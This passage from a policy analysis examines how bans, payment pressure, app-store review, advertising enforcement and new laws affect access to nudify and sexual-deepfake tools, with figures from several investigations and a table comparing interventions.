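The evidence for this is weak. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't be compared with earlier levels. They cover only 22 days of June, so if the monthly figures are plain totals, July would look about 40% higher even at the same daily rate. Alibaba also released a new version of its Wan video model in late July, which would have given people more to discuss. Finally, the rise was brief, but people who had permanently lost their main source of adapters would presumably have kept looking for another.

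The posts give a clearer picture of what changed. One user wrote in July that since Civitai's ban "we had to make private new ones", and complained that he couldn't find adapters for two of the women he wanted. In September another user asked for more adapters and was told that, because one of the best makers was American, he shared his only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. So the committed makers kept making and sharing adapters, but some of the people who depended on them couldn't get the ones they wanted. Two posts can't show how common either experience was.

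Medeiros and colleagues could have tested displacement better by comparing adapters of real people with adapters of fictional characters, which Civitai didn't ban. Apart from the ban's effects, the two should rise and fall together. If requests and links for adapters of real people rose on 4chan after May 2025 while those for fictional characters did not, new tools would be a poor explanation for the rise.

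### Pressure on payments

Payment firms can act much faster than a court, and against many sites at once. Ding and colleagues report that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay in 2025, asking them to stop serving sellers of sexual deepfakes and of the tools for making them. Some of these sellers displayed the payment firms' logos on their websites.

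This pressure worked on Civitai because it was a company with investors and ordinary customers. A nudify site can switch to cryptocurrency, which some already accept, but it would lose customers because paying that way is inconvenient, particularly for a 14-year-old. Other suppliers could put similar pressure on these sites. Ding and colleagues cite Indicator's audit of 85 nudify websites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 and that 53 let users sign in with Google.

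The main objection is that payment firms answer to nobody for what they remove. They want to avoid embarrassment and legal trouble, and banning too much is the easiest way to do so. Two of the models that users copied to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media notes that people might well use these for satire. Still, most of the models depicted famous women, and the site had years to set more precise rules itself.

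### What the app stores let through

The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes the most thorough recent test of app stores. The project, an American group that investigates technology companies, set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, with parental controls on one of each. Staff searched for 14 terms, from "nudify" to "AI photo editor", and tried the first 15 apps from each search on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

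Both stores blocked the most obvious search terms, such as "nudify" and "undress". Less obvious terms still led to dozens of apps that could undress a woman or put her into pornography, whether or not parental controls were on. The project found 135 such apps across the four accounts. Parental controls depend on age ratings, which are based on what developers say about their own apps.

Together, the apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Like the project's January total, these figures include everyone who wanted an ordinary photo or video editor, so they don't measure misuse. The revenue is more than 100 times Indicator's estimate for the whole nudify business. The totals also depend heavily on which apps the project finds, and Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* gave only 483 million downloads for a different set.

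Face-swap apps show why ordinary and abusive tools are hard to separate. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps by hand. They found that 109 would make a sexual deepfake, 16 refused some attempts, and 30 refused every time. Makers mostly advertise the apps as a way to make friends laugh, but an app can be used for sexual deepfakes if its maker doesn't check for nudity. The 30 that always refused suggest that checking is practical.

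Apple changed its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment, according to 林 (2026) in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. The new rules explicitly ban apps that generate intimate images without consent and are stricter about hidden features. Apple says it already prohibited nudify apps, so the effect of the change will depend on enforcement. Google suspended some of the apps and restricted more search terms.

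Apps that Apple and Google removed from their app stores kept working on the project's test phones. But if an app sends photographs to its operator's computers for processing, a court or a hosting company could still shut down the service for everyone.

### Four hundred disposable apps

In November 2026, WIRED and AI Forensics exposed a network whose operators had prepared for removal from the start. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes more than 400 connected apps and web addresses that posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or fitness coaches. Once installed, an app contacted a server that controlled whether the user saw the harmless version or a hidden generator of sexual deepfakes. Arriving from an explicit advertisement on Facebook or Instagram appeared to unlock the generator, so a reviewer who opened the app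 normally would see only the harmless version.

AI Forensics found records of 444 apps in the network. On 11 September, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store, according to 林, so at most 11% were on sale that day. The operator evidently expected to lose apps. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report, says someone was at one point registering about 30 new websites a week for such apps.

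Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED got in touch, and Apple removed 19 after WIRED sent it the addresses. Apple said the developers had swapped in pornographic content after the apps passed review. The 27 apps on Google Play had about 350,000 downloads between them. That is tiny next to 5.5 billion, but it is a much better indication of how many people wanted a sexual deepfake, because advertisements for deepfakes were how the operator found its customers. (Some of the 350,000 may have sincerely wanted a portrait of their dog.)

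The advertisements may be a better target than the apps. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 ads that matched the network's pattern in 2026. 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* describes a separate service that relied almost completely on advertising. When Meta removed the service's pages, the operator made new ones with AI-generated profile pictures and new web addresses.

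Replacing pages is easy, but Meta has also missed advertisers it should have recognised. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the advertisements promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. Checking new advertisements against those reports would have caught about half of them. Meta says it has acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the disguised network and blocked 209 of the network's apps from advertising, but similar advertisements were still appearing when WIRED finished its investigation.

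### San Francisco's letters

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, began by suing the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024). By February 2026, he had sued the operators of 22 (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

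In July 2026 Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, most of which were advertised as face-swap tools. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) says he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. According to TechSpot, he argues that the companies are "aiding and abetting" illegal sales because they host the apps, process the payments and take a share.

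No court has ruled on that argument, but it would give the stores a reason to look for these apps themselves. Until now, they have often acted after outsiders found the apps. The October tests found many nudify apps two months after Chiu's deadline, but they don't show whether his 13 were among them.

An app store has more power over a company that depends on being listed there. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report from April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. The same threat would matter much less to an operator with 400 spare apps.

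### Laws against the tools

Most American laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares the picture. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly covered technology companies or developers. Of those, the California and New York laws concern websites where people post images. The laws that reach the tools differ a good deal:

- Tennessee made it an offence in 2025 to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software designed for creating the illegal material.
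- Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used for a deepfake, if it lacked reasonable safeguards.
- Texas has a law on making sexual deepfakes that also addresses the providers and developers of AI applications.
- Minnesota, which passed its law in May 2026 after the other 63, forbids the owner of a website, app or program to let people nudify pictures with it.

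Tennessee's law would probably not cover a general-purpose face-swap program, because the program isn't designed for abuse. Arkansas's test depends on how someone used the program and what safeguards it had, and could in principle apply to the developer of an open model that anyone can run without its filter. Ding and colleagues think Minnesota's law covers nudify apps but not the models behind them.

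Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would make creating or supplying nudify tools a crime. It added the offence to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in spring 2026, although new offences of this kind usually take effect only once ministers set a date. Previously, British law covered the person who made the picture but not the supplier of the tool.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add AI systems that generate intimate images without consent to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so any enforcement has only just begun. Medeiros and colleagues write that the ban will start in December 2027 at the earliest, but they may have confused it with the rules for high-risk systems, many of which the same agreement postponed to that date.

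These laws all work best against a supplier with an address and a bank account. The disguised network appeared to be the work of Chinese developers and a company registered in Hong Kong. Meta had already banned that company from advertising in 2025, after it failed to comply with a legal demand, but tens of thousands of advertisements followed.

### The case for friction

Kamachee and colleagues reject the common "cat-out-of-the-bag" defence, that restricting one tool is pointless while others exist. They argue that a measure can be worthwhile even if it stops only some of the harm, a principle known as harm reduction, and that the defence is wrong about how people take up technology. Availability is a matter of degree, because people have to hear about a tool, find it, get it working and sometimes pay for it, and some drop out at each step.

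Suppose that 10,000 casual users each make two pictures of one person, and that 100 committed users each make 500 pictures of five people. If a removal deters 80% of the casual users and none of the committed ones, the number of misusers falls by 79% and the number of people targeted by 76%, but the number of pictures falls by only 23%. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits what is known about real users. A small number of people post a large share of the deepfakes on 4chan, while many offenders in surveys say they were only experimenting or having fun. Studies that count posts or pictures, as most forum research does, may therefore miss much of the benefit of friction.

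The reply is that committed users adapt and then help everyone else. If one of the 100 builds a new bot, most of the 8,000 people who gave up can come back with no more effort than before. Medeiros and colleagues describe the same thing happening on Reddit when a nudify bot stopped working. Its users complained about their lost credits, and one of them posted a referral link to an alternative. They conclude that acting at a single point is unlikely to be enough. A July 2026 report in the Daily Herald makes a similar point about teenagers. Chad Steel of George Mason University, who led a survey of 557 of them, said many already knew how to reach nudify services through messaging apps or websites. (The sample may be unusual, because far more of them reported being victims than in most surveys of teenagers.)

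Each argument is right about some removals, depending largely on how hard the removed item is to replace. An operator can easily replace a delisted app with a new disguised one, so delisting achieves almost nothing unless the store keeps finding the replacements. Replacing 50,000 adapters takes a great deal of unpaid work by people who also need somewhere to share them. Civitai's ban therefore probably did more lasting good than any single app removal, even though it left thousands of copies in circulation.

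| What is removed | Who probably stops | Who carries on | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code project | Beginners who follow a tutorial to a dead link | Programmers and anyone with a copy | GitHub's records of visits to removed pages and downloads of surviving copies |
| Adapters of real people | People who would download a likeness but not train one | Makers, and people with saved files | New adapters and requests each month, compared with those for fictional characters |
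| An app-store listing | Curious people, many of them young, who search the store | People who installed the app earlier or know a website or bot | Visits to nudify websites from iPhones and Android phones before and after a removal |
| Advertisements | People who weren't looking for such a tool | People who search for one | Where a service's new customers come from, before and after |
| Card payments | People unwilling to pay in cryptocurrency | Determined buyers and users of free tools | Sales records from payment firms or seized servers |

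The companies hold most of this data and have published very little of it. App-store removals would be the easiest to study, because Apple and Google often act at different times. If Apple removes a group of apps and Google doesn't, researchers could compare visits to nudify websites and bots from iPhones and Android phones over the following weeks. A rise on iPhones alone would mean that people had switched to those websites and bots, and comparing that rise with the number of people who had used the apps would show how many had given up.
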